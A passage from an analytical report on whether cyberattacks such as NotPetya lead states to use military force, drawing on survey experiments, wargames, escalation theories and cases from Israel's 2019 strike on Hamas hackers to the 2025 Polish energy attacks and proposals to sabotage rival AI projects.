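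The gap also appeared after a real operation. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll in which 42 per cent of Americans wanted offensive retaliation, by cyber or physical means, for Russia's SolarWinds espionage campaign. More than two-thirds wanted it when the pollsters described a Russian-sponsored theft of large amounts of personal data carried out in person. *Responding to Uncertainty* cautions that the difference has no clear explanation, because cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism provoke similar psychological reactions.

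A week before NotPetya, Kreps and Das (2017) published *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cyber security*, an experiment that came close to predicting the reaction to the attack. They gave 2,000 Americans a story about a Russian cyberattack and randomly varied four details. The attack either drained bank accounts or caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants. Bank customers lost $3 billion or $30 billion, and the meltdowns killed hundreds or thousands of people. Intelligence agencies thought Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" responsible, and that assessment either had bipartisan support or did not.

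In this experiment, deaths raised support for airstrikes by about 32 per cent but did not affect support for sanctions or a similar cyberattack in return. A tenfold increase in the scale of the harm raised support for airstrikes by less than 4 per cent, just short of statistical significance. Agreement between the parties raised support for every kind of retaliation by about 6 per cent. The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, lies between the two bank losses in the experiment, so the results are consistent with the lack of public pressure for a strike.

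Kreps and Das acknowledge that the comparison between money and lives is flawed, because a nuclear meltdown spreads radiation and fear as well as killing more people than a bank theft. Less reassuringly, about a third of respondents across all the scenarios supported airstrikes on Russia, a nuclear power, which shows that some people will endorse a very dangerous act when a survey offers it as an option.

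*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) describes an October 2018 experiment with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Participants watched realistic television news reports of an attack on a railway, except for a control group that saw no report. In one version, a train derailed, killing seven passengers. In another, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each report described the attack as either a cyberattack or a conventional one.

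When passengers died, support for retaliation was about as strong after a cyberattack as after a conventional attack. Support was lowest when a cyberattack only stole money, at about 0.4 points below the comparison group on a six-point scale. Anger, but not anxiety, explained much of the demand for retaliation. Most of the effect came from British and Israeli respondents, while American answers barely varied. The attackers were unidentified terrorists, so the results may not carry over to an attack by another government.

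These two experiments suggest a line between attacks that kill and attacks that do not. Leal and Musgrave's *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023) instead found that Americans' support for harsher retaliation rose gradually with deaths and economic damage. It used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of an event at once to measure how much each one matters. Respondents generally wanted to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, and they favoured harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individual hackers.

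In a survey experiment summarised in The World's *Ladder Theory* (2022), respondents thought billions of dollars in damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. This is the strongest survey evidence that an attack like NotPetya could create pressure for a tougher response. But the respondents were judging a hypothetical attack, and NotPetya's scattered losses and slow attribution may have weakened any such pressure.

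According to *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, doubt about who carried out an attack reduces support for retaliation, although Americans give rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies. Kreps and Das found that doubt had no such effect, perhaps because their respondents saw little difference between "probably" and "almost certainly". Britain's assessment of NotPetya used "almost certainly", so uncertainty alone should not have kept the public from calling for retaliation once governments had named the culprit.

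Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use* (2026) reports an experiment on which weapons people are willing to use. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to judge military strikes that differed in weapon, civilian casualties and chance of success. The type of weapon mattered even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. Respondents favoured cyberattacks most, ahead of conventional strikes. A government that wants to respond to a cyberattack with one of its own would therefore face less public resistance than one that wants to respond with bombing.

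### What players did in wargames

In a wargame described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), players representing the leadership in Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically rather than launch offensive cyber operations. When the researchers gave a similar choice to 800 people in an online survey, about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation and only 18 per cent chose escalatory offensive measures.

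Jensen and Valeriano, who helped compile the incident catalogue, reported similar results in 2019. When people responding to a military crisis had a wide range of measures to choose from, they more often used cyber options to calm the crisis than to make it worse. This suggests that having cyber weapons can help a leader avoid force, but it doesn't show how a leader would react to a severe cyberattack. A state choosing a mild cyber operation is in a very different position from one whose hospitals have just lost their computers.

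The largest of these crisis games, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), had 580 players and covered the most dangerous case, an attack on the networks that control nuclear weapons. The researchers tested whether uncertainty about cyber weapons would lead players to strike first or hold back, and whether certainty would lead them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

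Overconfidence was more dangerous than fear of a cyber weakness, which did not push players into using nuclear weapons early. Players who trusted their ability to hack the enemy's nuclear systems had an incentive to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. A known weakness in a side's own systems encouraged players to automate the decision to launch or delegate it in advance, which created a different risk.

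NotPetya provides little evidence about any of this because it was not aimed at nuclear forces, and the countries it spilled over into were not in a military crisis with Russia at the time.

### Why cyber operations may be poor tools of escalation

Borghard and Lonergan attribute the lack of escalation to the practical limits of cyber weapons. A state that wants to hit back hard needs a way into the right network, and it may not have one in a crisis. Unlike a bomb, malware often works only on particular software, and one update can shut the attacker out. Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities "rarely last 6 months, let alone 6 years". While a state looks for another way in, leaders have time to calm down and negotiate.

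The preparations for NotPetya support this argument. The attackers had planted their first backdoor in M.E.Doc ten weeks before the attack, and an update without the backdoor may have spoiled their attempt in May. But Borghard and Lonergan write mainly about the victim's reply. Nobody outside government knows whether the United States had suitable access to Russian networks, though after nearly eight months, lack of time was not an obvious obstacle.

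The effects of a cyberattack are also uncertain and usually limited. Borghard and Lonergan illustrate the limits with Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012, some of them for weeks. The storm killed 159 people there directly or indirectly, about 50 of them because of the long power cuts. A cyberattack that caused a similar blackout might therefore kill fewer people than even a limited military operation. Borghard and Lonergan also cite NotPetya as evidence, since no state treated it as an act of war despite its high cost.

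The hurricane comparison is less reassuring than claimed, because a government might not tolerate 50 deaths caused by a foreign military in peacetime, even if that number is small by the standards of war. In the railway experiment, support for retaliation was strong after only seven deaths. NotPetya supports the claim that financial losses alone rarely lead to the use of force, but it offers no evidence about how a government would respond to a long winter blackout.

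An attacker who uses a secret way into a network also usually reveals it, and loses whatever intelligence it was providing. Preparing the intelligence for an operation may take up to a hundred times as much effort as the operation itself, so a government has good reason to save its best access for a greater emergency. NotPetya doesn't fit this argument well, because its makers gave up access to most Ukrainian businesses in a single morning, although they may have had other ways in.

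Borghard and Lonergan argue that states will rarely respond to malware with military force, because malware seldom causes the casualties that lead the public to demand it. The exception is when the stakes are very high and a state wants to escalate but has no suitable cyber weapon ready. It may then turn to physical force, so the limits of cyber weapons, which usually help calm a crisis, could make it more dangerous.

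The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer attributes the weakness of cyber operations to a trade-off in which improving speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Hackers must work secretly inside systems that other people built and run. If they move fast, they learn less about those systems and are more likely to make mistakes. If they aim for severe effects, they are more likely to be discovered or to cause damage they didn't want.

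NotPetya is one of the clearest examples of an attacker losing control. The malware was fast and destructive, but it spread to countries that Russia may not have meant to hit, and even to Russia itself. This trade-off between control and speed and destructiveness helps explain why such an attack is a poor way to put pressure on one government. It also creates a risk of escalation, because an attacker who loses control may cross another country's threshold for war by accident.

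### Does the calm depend on peace?

Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have so far kept conflicts from growing, but doubt that this will hold in a serious crisis. They cite June 2019, when Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyber operation instead, and Iran did not respond violently. Cyber operations substituted for force because neither side wanted a war.

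They call this effect a pressure release and describe three ways it might fail. The table compares all four mechanisms with NotPetya.

| Mechanism | When it operates | What happens | Fit with NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure release | Relative peace, or both sides want to limit the conflict | States use cyber operations in place of force | Partial: the bystanders used no force, but the attack came during a war and did not replace one |
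| Spark | States compete ever harder in cyberspace | A cyberattack sets off a crisis that leads to force | Poor: the attack led to accusations and sanctions |
| Pull out the big guns | Political crises become frequent | The threat of war makes states launch harsher cyberattacks | Partial: Russia used unusually destructive malware against a country it was fighting |
| Escalation inversion | War seems close | States rush to strike first with cyber weapons and so hasten the war | None: Russia and the bystanders were not close to war |

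The most worrying mechanism in "The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability" is the inversion itself, in which a crisis gives governments reason to attack first. A secret way into an enemy's network may disappear at any time, so a government that expects war has a reason to use it while it still works. It may also think a cyberattack is less provocative than a missile, and so take a risk it would otherwise avoid. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, called the incentives to begin a conflict with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "enormous". American intelligence and defence leaders gave Congress a similar warning in 2017.

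Healey and Jervis see danger even in the firebreak that Kreps and Schneider found, because an enemy may be tempted to try a surprise cyberattack if Americans would not take it very seriously. This is a fair warning about how an attacker might reason, but it assumes that the attacker expects the public's restraint to last. The experiments in which cyberattacks cause deaths suggest that restraint might not last.

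The historian Lawrence Freedman argues that an attacker who cuts the power still has to turn that into a political gain, and that the victim can reply with conventional forces while engineers restore electricity. That makes a surprise attack less attractive to a careful government, though not to one that believes war is coming anyway.

### Starting a nuclear war by mistake

All of these theories assume that the victim roughly understands what has happened. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) considers what could happen if the victim does not. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state prompts a move to a more dangerous kind of conflict without intending to.

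Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one discovers the other's malware in a network that serves its nuclear forces. The intruder may only be reading messages, but spying and sabotage begin with the same break-in, and the defender may not have time to find out which this is. If its leaders conclude that the enemy is about to disable their nuclear weapons, they may feel pressure to use some of them first. Acton calls this "use-'em-before-you-lose-'em" pressure. Leaders can feel it even if the malware could not really have disabled the weapons.

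Malware could also spread by accident from ordinary military networks to nuclear ones, or a third country could break in and the victim could blame its opponent. The risk is greatest in a war, when leaders already expect an attack and have little time to investigate.

NotPetya reached even the Chernobyl nuclear site, which makes the accidental spread of malware easier to imagine. It is not known to have entered any network that controls nuclear weapons, and such networks are normally isolated from ordinary office systems. NotPetya was also disguised as criminal ransomware, and a similar disguise could lead a government to blame the wrong attacker. Governments took months to accuse Russia, which did little harm in peacetime, but leaders in the middle of a war might have only minutes or hours to decide.

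There is little direct evidence for Acton's account because the event it describes has never happened. Schneider (2026) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that far too much of the research on this subject rests on "unfounded hypotheses" about what cyber weapons can do and how leaders would respond. For instance, scholars have argued both that uncertainty about cyber weaknesses encourages a first strike and that it makes leaders more careful. In a Texas National Security Review interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026), she said that almost all beliefs about nuclear policy are also based on theory.

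Her game with 580 players is one of the few attempts to test the question with data. The results count against the idea that fear of hacking leads straight to nuclear use, but they support a related worry, that leaders who are confident in their own hacking abilities will take greater risks. The evidence is limited because players know they face no real attack. The game makes Acton's scenario seem less likely but does not rule it out, and even a small chance of nuclear war matters.

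### How far the evidence can be trusted

Severe cyberattacks are too rare to give a reliable estimate of how often they lead to armed conflict. If ten attacks as serious as NotPetya had taken place, each with the same chance of leading to force, and none had done so, that chance could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would take about thirty such cases without an armed reply to bring the upper limit below 10 per cent. The hundreds of minor intrusions on record don't help much with this estimate, because nobody expected states to go to war over incidents such as the theft of emails.

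Attackers also choose their targets, and if they deliberately stay below the level at which they expect a victim to use force, the record will show no escalation even if victims are ready to fight. Eichensehr mentions the possibility that Russia limited its cyberattacks in 2022 because it feared that spillover would draw in NATO, but she doubts that this explains much, given how little else had deterred Moscow.

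NotPetya is unusually useful evidence on this question. If the damage abroad was unintended, as ESET thought, the attackers did not plan it around what Denmark or the United States would tolerate. The lack of an armed response would then reflect the victims' restraint and not only the attackers' caution. But NotPetya is a single case, and Russia's nuclear weapons gave the victims a reason for restraint unrelated to the malware.

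Secrecy also leaves gaps in the record. Healey and Jervis point to press reports that in 2018 Trump gave the CIA more freedom to carry out cyberattacks on Iranian infrastructure. Later Iranian or Russian operations may have been reprisals for undisclosed American ones, in which case researchers have miscounted them as unprovoked. Missile strikes are much harder to hide, so secrecy distorts the evidence on the intensification of cyber conflict more than the evidence on armed replies to cyberattacks.

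The people surveyed were responding to hypothetical attacks and had little at stake. Most were Americans, and several studies recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Leaders deciding how to respond to a real attack have secret intelligence, advisers and a personal stake in the outcome. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which responses a government could defend in public than of which one it would choose.

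Timing may also explain why cyberattacks have not led to war. Healey and Jervis note that nearly all cyber conflict has taken place since the Cold War ended in 1991, a period when the major powers were avoiding armed attacks of any kind on one another. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has since partly tested this explanation. Relations between Russia and NATO became far worse, and the satellite attack affected several member countries, yet the alliance did not respond with force. No one has yet seen how two nuclear powers would treat such an attack if their troops were already fighting each other.

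## When has a cyberattack been met with force, and would a worse one be?

Israel and the United States have both bombed hackers, but each did so in a war it was already fighting. No government is publicly known to have used military force against another state in response to a peacetime cyberattack. Cyberattacks on Albania in 2022 and Poland in 2025 were more clearly deliberate than NotPetya's spread abroad, and they led to a diplomatic break and to sanctions. None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone, so they are a poor guide to how a government would respond to one that did.

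### Israel's strike on a Hamas cyber unit, 2019

In early May 2019 Hamas, the armed Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attempted a cyberattack on Israel. An Israeli general said the aim was "harming the quality of life of Israeli citizens", according to Good Authority, a political science website. *Twenty years on* (2020), an article by lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that Israel blocked the attack before it did any known damage and never disclosed the target.

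Israel blamed Hamas immediately. On 4 May its aircraft bombed a seven-storey building in Gaza, and the next day the military announced on Twitter that "HamasCyberHQ.exe" had been removed. The Strategist's *HamasCyberHQ.exe has been removed* (2019) notes that the military said only that Hamas's hackers worked in the building, not that they had launched this attack from it. The building may already have been on a target list. If so, Israel had time to confirm who used it, and its response was less immediate than the announcement implied. However, the Red Cross lawyers report a claim that Israel chose the building using intelligence from its cyber defence.

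The two sides were already exchanging heavy fire. *Crossing a Cyber Rubicon?* (Chesney, 2019), an analysis by an American law professor, reports that over that weekend Hamas and Islamic Jihad, another armed group, launched more than 690 rockets and mortars, and Israel carried out some 320 airstrikes. The strike on the hackers partly destroyed their building. *Israeli attack against Hamas cyber headquarters in Gaza (2019)*, an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit, a reference site hosted by CCDCOE, found no official information on casualties. An Israeli spokesperson said that Hamas no longer had cyber capabilities. That was premature, since Israel bombed two more supposed Hamas cyber sites in May 2021, according to Cimpanu's *Israel bombed two Hamas cyber targets*.

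Some commentators called Israel's 2019 strike on Hamas's hackers the first time a state had bombed in response to a cyberattack. Chesney thinks this may be true but matters little, because the hackers were as lawful a target in that war as a military vehicle parked in a depot. Israel therefore did not have to show that the failed hack was an armed attack. Other critics argued that the strike was unnecessary because the hack had already failed. Chesney answers that the same people and machines could have launched another.

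That answer works only because the fighting was still going on. In peacetime, a state that had blocked a single cyberattack would struggle to show that bombing was necessary. The Strategist warns that other governments may overlook this difference because Israel presented the strike as a reply to the hack. The strike is a weak legal precedent, but a government looking for an excuse to use force could still cite it.

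### The killing of Junaid Hussain, 2015

Junaid Hussain, a 21-year-old British hacker, worked for the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria. He had released the personal details of about 1,300 American military and government employees and tried to direct violence against them, according to *Iraq progresses in ISIL fight; key extremist confirmed dead* (2015), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. American officials knew who he was and could find him, so attribution was not an obstacle.

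An American airstrike killed Hussain on 24 August 2015 in Raqqa, the Islamic State's stronghold in Syria. The United States was already bombing the group, and coalition aircraft carried out 39 strikes near a single Iraqi town in the week that CENTCOM confirmed his death. An earlier attempt on 13 August had only injured him. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, that attempt also killed three civilians and injured five, and these casualties did not become public for more than five months.

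The American military justified killing Hussain mainly by citing his efforts to recruit people in the West for attacks. It treated him as a dangerous member of an enemy force, and his hacking was one of several reasons to pursue him. The case offers little evidence of how one state would respond to another's malware. It does illustrate a practical problem with physical retaliation, since hackers can work from ordinary buildings with civilians nearby.

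### The American operation against Iran, 2019

In June 2019, a cyberattack followed a physical attack. Iran shot down an American drone that it said was in its airspace, which the United States denied. The same day, President Trump called off an airstrike on Iran, and American forces launched a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

Accounts of the harm from the U.S. cyberattack on Iran differ, though both may be correct. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (2019) reports that officials told the Associated Press the attack disabled systems controlling rocket and missile launchers. Two months later, *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakishima and Sonne, 2019) described the loss of a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to target oil tankers.

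There was little doubt about who was responsible, because American officials described the operation anonymously within two days. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, Iran's communications minister said that the Americans "have not yet carried out a successful attack". Whether or not this was true, a government that denies being harmed doesn't have to explain why it isn't retaliating.

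The two countries were in a severe crisis but not at war. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement and imposed several rounds of sanctions, and it blamed Iran for explosions on two oil tankers that month. Iran is not known to have used force in reply to the cyber operation. Trump said the cancelled airstrike would not have been "proportionate" and promised more sanctions, according to the German broadcaster DW.

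Healey and Jervis treat the episode as an example of cyber operations replacing force. The Associated Press account makes that a little less certain. American planners had developed the operation over several weeks and offered it as an option after the tanker explosions, before Iran shot down the drone, so Trump might have approved it alongside an airstrike. Still, it gave him another way to respond when he decided against bombing.

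### Albania and Article 5, 2022

Albania went further towards claiming collective defence than any of NotPetya's victims is known to have gone. On 15 July 2022 hackers attacked its government networks with ransomware and then a wiper. About 95 per cent of Albanian government services were online, so the shutdown of the national portal cut citizens off from most of them. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, the hackers had broken in about fourteen months earlier and periodically copied officials' email.

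The White House said the attack "destroyed government data", but Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said there had been "no irreversible wiping" and that the damage was minimal compared with what the attackers wanted. Both statements appear in the Iran Primer, a reference site on Iran. Rama had a reason to reassure the public, but on either account Albania got its systems back within weeks.

Rama and the United States both blamed Iran on 7 September, 54 days after the attack. The FBI and Microsoft had helped investigate. The attackers had posed as angry Albanians under the name Homeland Justice, but their motive suggested they were foreign. Albania shelters about 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group, which had planned a conference near the port of Durrës for later in July. In their ransom note, the attackers complained about taxes being spent on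 "DURRES terrorists".

Albania and Iran had not been fighting, though Albania had expelled the Iranian ambassador in 2018 and two more envoys the next year. After the cyberattack, Albania broke off diplomatic relations and gave the embassy's staff 24 hours to leave, the first country to do so over a cyberattack. Two days later hackers struck again, and Albania had to suspend the police system that records border crossings. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister.

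NATO's members said they would consider "possible collective responses". When a reporter asked whether the United States would support a joint response, the White House press secretary said that Article 5 required "multiple processes" and that the allies would make their own decisions, according to Al Arabiya (2022). Albania considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. In a letter to the United Nations, it called the attack an "aggression", a term associated with war, but also described it as a breach of the norms of "peacetime" behaviour, which puts the attack outside war.

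Iran's cyberattack on Albania partly tests the idea that governments would have held back from using force over NotPetya even if the attacker had been a state without nuclear weapons. Iran had none and targeted Albania deliberately, and the United States, Albania's most powerful ally, agreed that Iran was responsible, yet nobody used force. The test is only partial because the attack did much less harm than NotPetya and Albania could hardly have struck Iran without American help.

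### The Viasat attack, 2022

The satellite attack of 24 February 2022 resembles NotPetya most closely in its spillover. Hackers broke into a network run for Viasat, an American satellite company, and sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. The attack disconnected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Viasat found no physical damage and said a factory reset could restore the modems, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get people online quickly. Lawyers could have the same argument about these modems as about NotPetya's wiped computers.

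In Germany, the wind turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines, according to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the turbines malfunctioned, but Enercon's statement to The Stack, another technology publication, described a lost satellite link, not broken machinery.

When Western governments blamed Russia, the EU said the attack had helped Russia's military action. Ukraine was already resisting the invasion with all the force it had. Germany, Poland and France, which were not at war with Russia, condemned the attack. Their relations with Moscow were already collapsing, so they had less to lose by responding harshly than the victims of NotPetya had in 2018. They imposed economic sanctions and sent arms to Ukraine, but far more because of the invasion than because of the attack on the modems.

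### The attack on Polish energy sites, 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a power plant that heats homes for almost half a million customers. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged the software on industrial controllers and deleted system files. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating power. At the power plant, security software blocked data-wiping malware before it could run. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compared the attacks to "deliberate arson".

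The team later found that the harm was worse than it first reported. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), hackers had also reached a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 residents and shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system. They got in through a private mobile data network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. The operators responded fast enough that nobody lost heating.

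Prime Minister Donald Tusk blamed groups "directly linked to the Russian services" seventeen days after the attack, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). Specialists disagreed about which service was involved. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped heavily with those of a hacking group called Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reports that analysts link this group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. It also reports that the security firms ESET and Dragos favoured a different group with moderate confidence. ESET named Sandworm, the military intelligence unit behind NotPetya, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026).

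The dispute hardly matters in law, since Russia is responsible for both services. But it would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to use force, because bombing the wrong agency's building would not stop further attacks.

Some Polish ministers talked as if their country were at war with Russia, though it was not. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister, said that "digital tanks are already here" and that the country had been close to a blackout (Krychkovska and Oliynyk, 2026, *Poland came very close to blackout in December due to Russian cyberattack*). Tusk contradicted the blackout claim, saying that the transmission network had never been in danger. In October 2026 Gawkowski told Euronews (2026) that Poland was in a digital war with Russia.

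Poland's actual response was much milder. It prepared a stricter cybersecurity law and waited for its allies, who acted on 13 July 2026, 196 days after the attack. The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, and Britain added 24 names to its own list, according to Ormiston (2026). In EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, the EU held Centre 16 responsible for spying and for sabotaging critical infrastructure. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* points out that the EU did not add the centre itself to that day's list. The Polish foreign ministry said in the government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) that Russia had violated international law, and promised to use "all available diplomatic tools".

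It is unclear whether the sanctions changed anything. In November 2026, Wirtualna Polska's *Cyberataki na sklepy to nie przypadek. Tak działała Rosja w przeszłości* compared a series of cyberattacks on shops in western Europe with earlier Russian operations, though Russia has not admitted to them.

Poland had better grounds for a tough response than the countries NotPetya hit without targeting them. The attackers had chosen Poland as their target and stopped physical machinery, and its government suspected Russia within weeks. But the country's defences largely worked, so the case shows how Poland treated a failed attempt to cut off heating in winter, not what it would have done if hundreds of thousands of people had lost it.

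### Cyberattacks in the 2026 war with Iran

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began at the end of February 2026, and hackers linked to Iran soon struck countries that supported the campaign. Homeland Justice attacked the Albanian parliament's email, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site. Albania had condemned Iran and backed military action against it. Tirana Times reported that the authorities had not confirmed how much the hackers had taken or destroyed. Handala then attacked the American company Stryker in March.

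Both groups claim responsibility under names that let Iran deny involvement, but Albania and its allies had already tied Homeland Justice to Iran in 2022. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran that year, so it had already used its strongest diplomatic response.

These attacks followed the bombing, so they did not cause the war. They are also poor tests of how a government would respond to a cyberattack alone, because the United States was already using force against Iran when Stryker's computers failed, and any later American strike would have had many other reasons. For a strike to count as a reply to the hack, the government would at least have to justify it publicly as one, as Israel did in 2019.

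### Has force ever followed outside a war?

No state is known to have answered a cyberattack with force outside an existing war. The two clear examples of force against hackers were in Gaza and Raqqa, where Israeli and American aircraft were already bombing Hamas and the Islamic State. Both groups were armed groups without nuclear weapons, and one more strike added little to the cost or danger. A first strike by Denmark or Albania on another state would have started a war.

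Chesney gives a hypothetical example of a true precedent, in which Iran's Revolutionary Guards try and fail to damage an American factory with Trisis, malware aimed at industrial systems, and the United States fires missiles at one of the Guards' buildings in Tehran. American lawyers would then have to show that a failed hack was an armed attack, and that missiles were necessary after engineers had already stopped it. No government has publicly had to make that argument.

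Chesney suspects that Russia or others may have struck hackers during the wars in Ukraine and Syria without announcing it, though those would also be wartime strikes. A peacetime missile strike on another state's hackers would be hard to hide, but sabotage or an assassination might not be.

Physical damage has not changed the pattern either. Iran is not known to have used force over Predatory Sparrow's attacks on its steelworks in June 2022. Derbyshire and colleagues report that the hackers said they had warned the emergency services to avoid casualties. Iran may have replied with the cyberattack on Albania a few weeks later. The Cyber Law Toolkit notes that the logo of the attackers in Albania, Homeland Justice, seems to refer to Predatory Sparrow, and Microsoft thought that they had copied Predatory Sparrow's messages to signal retaliation. If that is right, Iran answered physical sabotage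 with malware, against a country that was merely sheltering its opponents.

### What would have to change about NotPetya

The table compares NotPetya with the later attacks on five features that might make a government more willing to fight.

| Attack | Known deaths | Physical harm | Main victim | Time to public blame | Aimed at the country deciding how to respond? | Force in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
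| NotPetya, 2017 | None | Wiped computers | Ukraine, with dozens of bystanders | 4 days (Ukraine), 233 (partners) | Yes for Ukraine, disputed for the rest | None |
| Hamas attempt, 2019 | None | None | Israel | About a day | Yes | Airstrike, during fighting |
| American operation on Iran, 2019 | None | Disabled military systems | Iran | About two days, through the press | Yes | None |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | None | Yes | Iran | Hackers claimed it, sponsor unconfirmed | Yes | None |
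| Albania, 2022 | None | Disabled or wiped systems | Albania | 54 days | Yes | None |
| Viasat, 2022 | None | Disabled modems | Ukraine, with bystanders | Under three months | Yes for Ukraine | None by bystanders |
| Poland, 2025 | None | Damaged controllers, stopped turbine | Poland | 17 days (Poland), 196 (EU and Britain) | Yes | None |

The only attack that was answered with a bombing did no damage, so whether the countries were already fighting predicts the response better than any of the five features does. But nobody is known to have died in any of these attacks, which makes the table less reassuring about how a country would respond to a deadly one.

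Deaths would probably make the most difference. They would remove the legal doubt about whether wiping a computer counts as damage, and the railway experiment suggests that the public would stop treating a cyberattack more leniently than a bomb. The deaths would have to be sudden and easy to trace. If the Polish attack had succeeded, some people might have died of cold over the following days, but doctors would have recorded many of those deaths as heart attacks or pneumonia. Officials might have needed weeks to estimate the number, and the attacker could have blamed the weather. There would be much less room for dispute if a chemical plant exploded because malware had switched off its safety system.

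A cyberattack that killed a few people might not be met with force, especially if the attacker had nuclear weapons. Britain responded to the murder of Alexander Litvinenko only by expelling diplomats. To provoke a military response, a cyberattack would have to kill too many people for governments to treat it as murder by a foreign intelligence service.

Physical destruction without deaths mainly affects the legal case for responding with force. If NotPetya had burned out its victims' machines, more governments would have accepted that it was a use of force, and the United States would have had a case under its own broad view of self-defence. The cyberattack on Iran's steelworks suggests that a government with a better legal claim may still not act on it.

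If NotPetya had struck only one country, that country could have cited the whole loss in its claim. A loss of $10 billion would have been about 3 per cent of Denmark's GDP in 2017, six times the share that Ukraine is estimated to have lost. The Danish government could then have argued that its economy was in danger, and under the French position it might have called NotPetya an armed attack. The same loss would have had little effect on the American economy. A concentrated attack is far more dangerous to a small country than to a large one, and a small country would usually need allies before it could respond with force.

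Quick attribution would help a victim show that force was necessary, but only if the attack was still going on. It would have made little difference to NotPetya, which was over within hours, but could matter in a campaign that continued for weeks. Speed also brings a risk of error. Poland was right to suspect Russia after seventeen days, but the experts had not agreed on which Russian agency was responsible, and a government under pressure to strike back might not have waited for them to agree.

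Clear intent makes another attack more likely, which also strengthens the case for force. Albania, for example, was attacked again two days after it accused Iran. But intent was clear in most of the cases in the table, and the victims responded with sanctions and a break in diplomatic relations. Clear intent alone therefore seems to lead to a harsher political response without pushing the victim towards war.

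States might no longer hold back from using force if several of these changes came together. Suppose malware wrecked a Danish chemical plant and killed hundreds of people within hours, and within days Denmark's allies agreed that a foreign military had done it on purpose and was preparing to do it again. Under nearly every published legal position, that would be an armed attack. If the attacker were a state without nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine the allies ruling out a military response. If it were Russia, they would still have strong reasons to look for a response that did not lead to nuclear war, perhaps a severe cyber operation of their own.

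The same malware would be more likely to provoke a military response during a crisis. If an Iranian cyberattack had killed American sailors in the week Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, plans for an airstrike would have been ready and the argument for restraint would have been much weaker.

### Sabotage of AI projects

Some strategists want states to rely on this kind of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would sabotage any rival project that threatened to gain a decisive lead in advanced AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible steps range from spying, to cyberattacks that spoil a model's training or disable a data centre's power and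 cooling, to physical strikes on the data centre.

The cases above give the idea some support at its lower steps, because Iran and Poland both suffered sabotage by another state's hackers and did not respond with force. But they could repair most of the damage. A government that believed its future security depended on an AI project might see an attack on that project very differently, and might suspect that the hacking was the first stage of a bombing campaign.

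The plan also differs from nuclear deterrence because the saboteurs would have to act first, on uncertain intelligence about a rival's progress, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Training a powerful model is not an armed attack, so under the UN Charter it would not justify bombing a data centre. Bombing one would be an armed attack, and the country attacked would have the right to defend itself by force. The threat of sabotage is meant to prevent a war, but it could start one if either side misjudged how close the other was to success.

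AI could also shorten the preparation for attacks. NotPetya already spread without human direction, but preparing it took weeks, and preparing the attack on Albania took more than a year. If AI agents could do that work in days, a state could prepare many attacks at once during a crisis. Leaders would then lose some of the delay that, in Borghard and Lonergan's account, gives them time to calm down.

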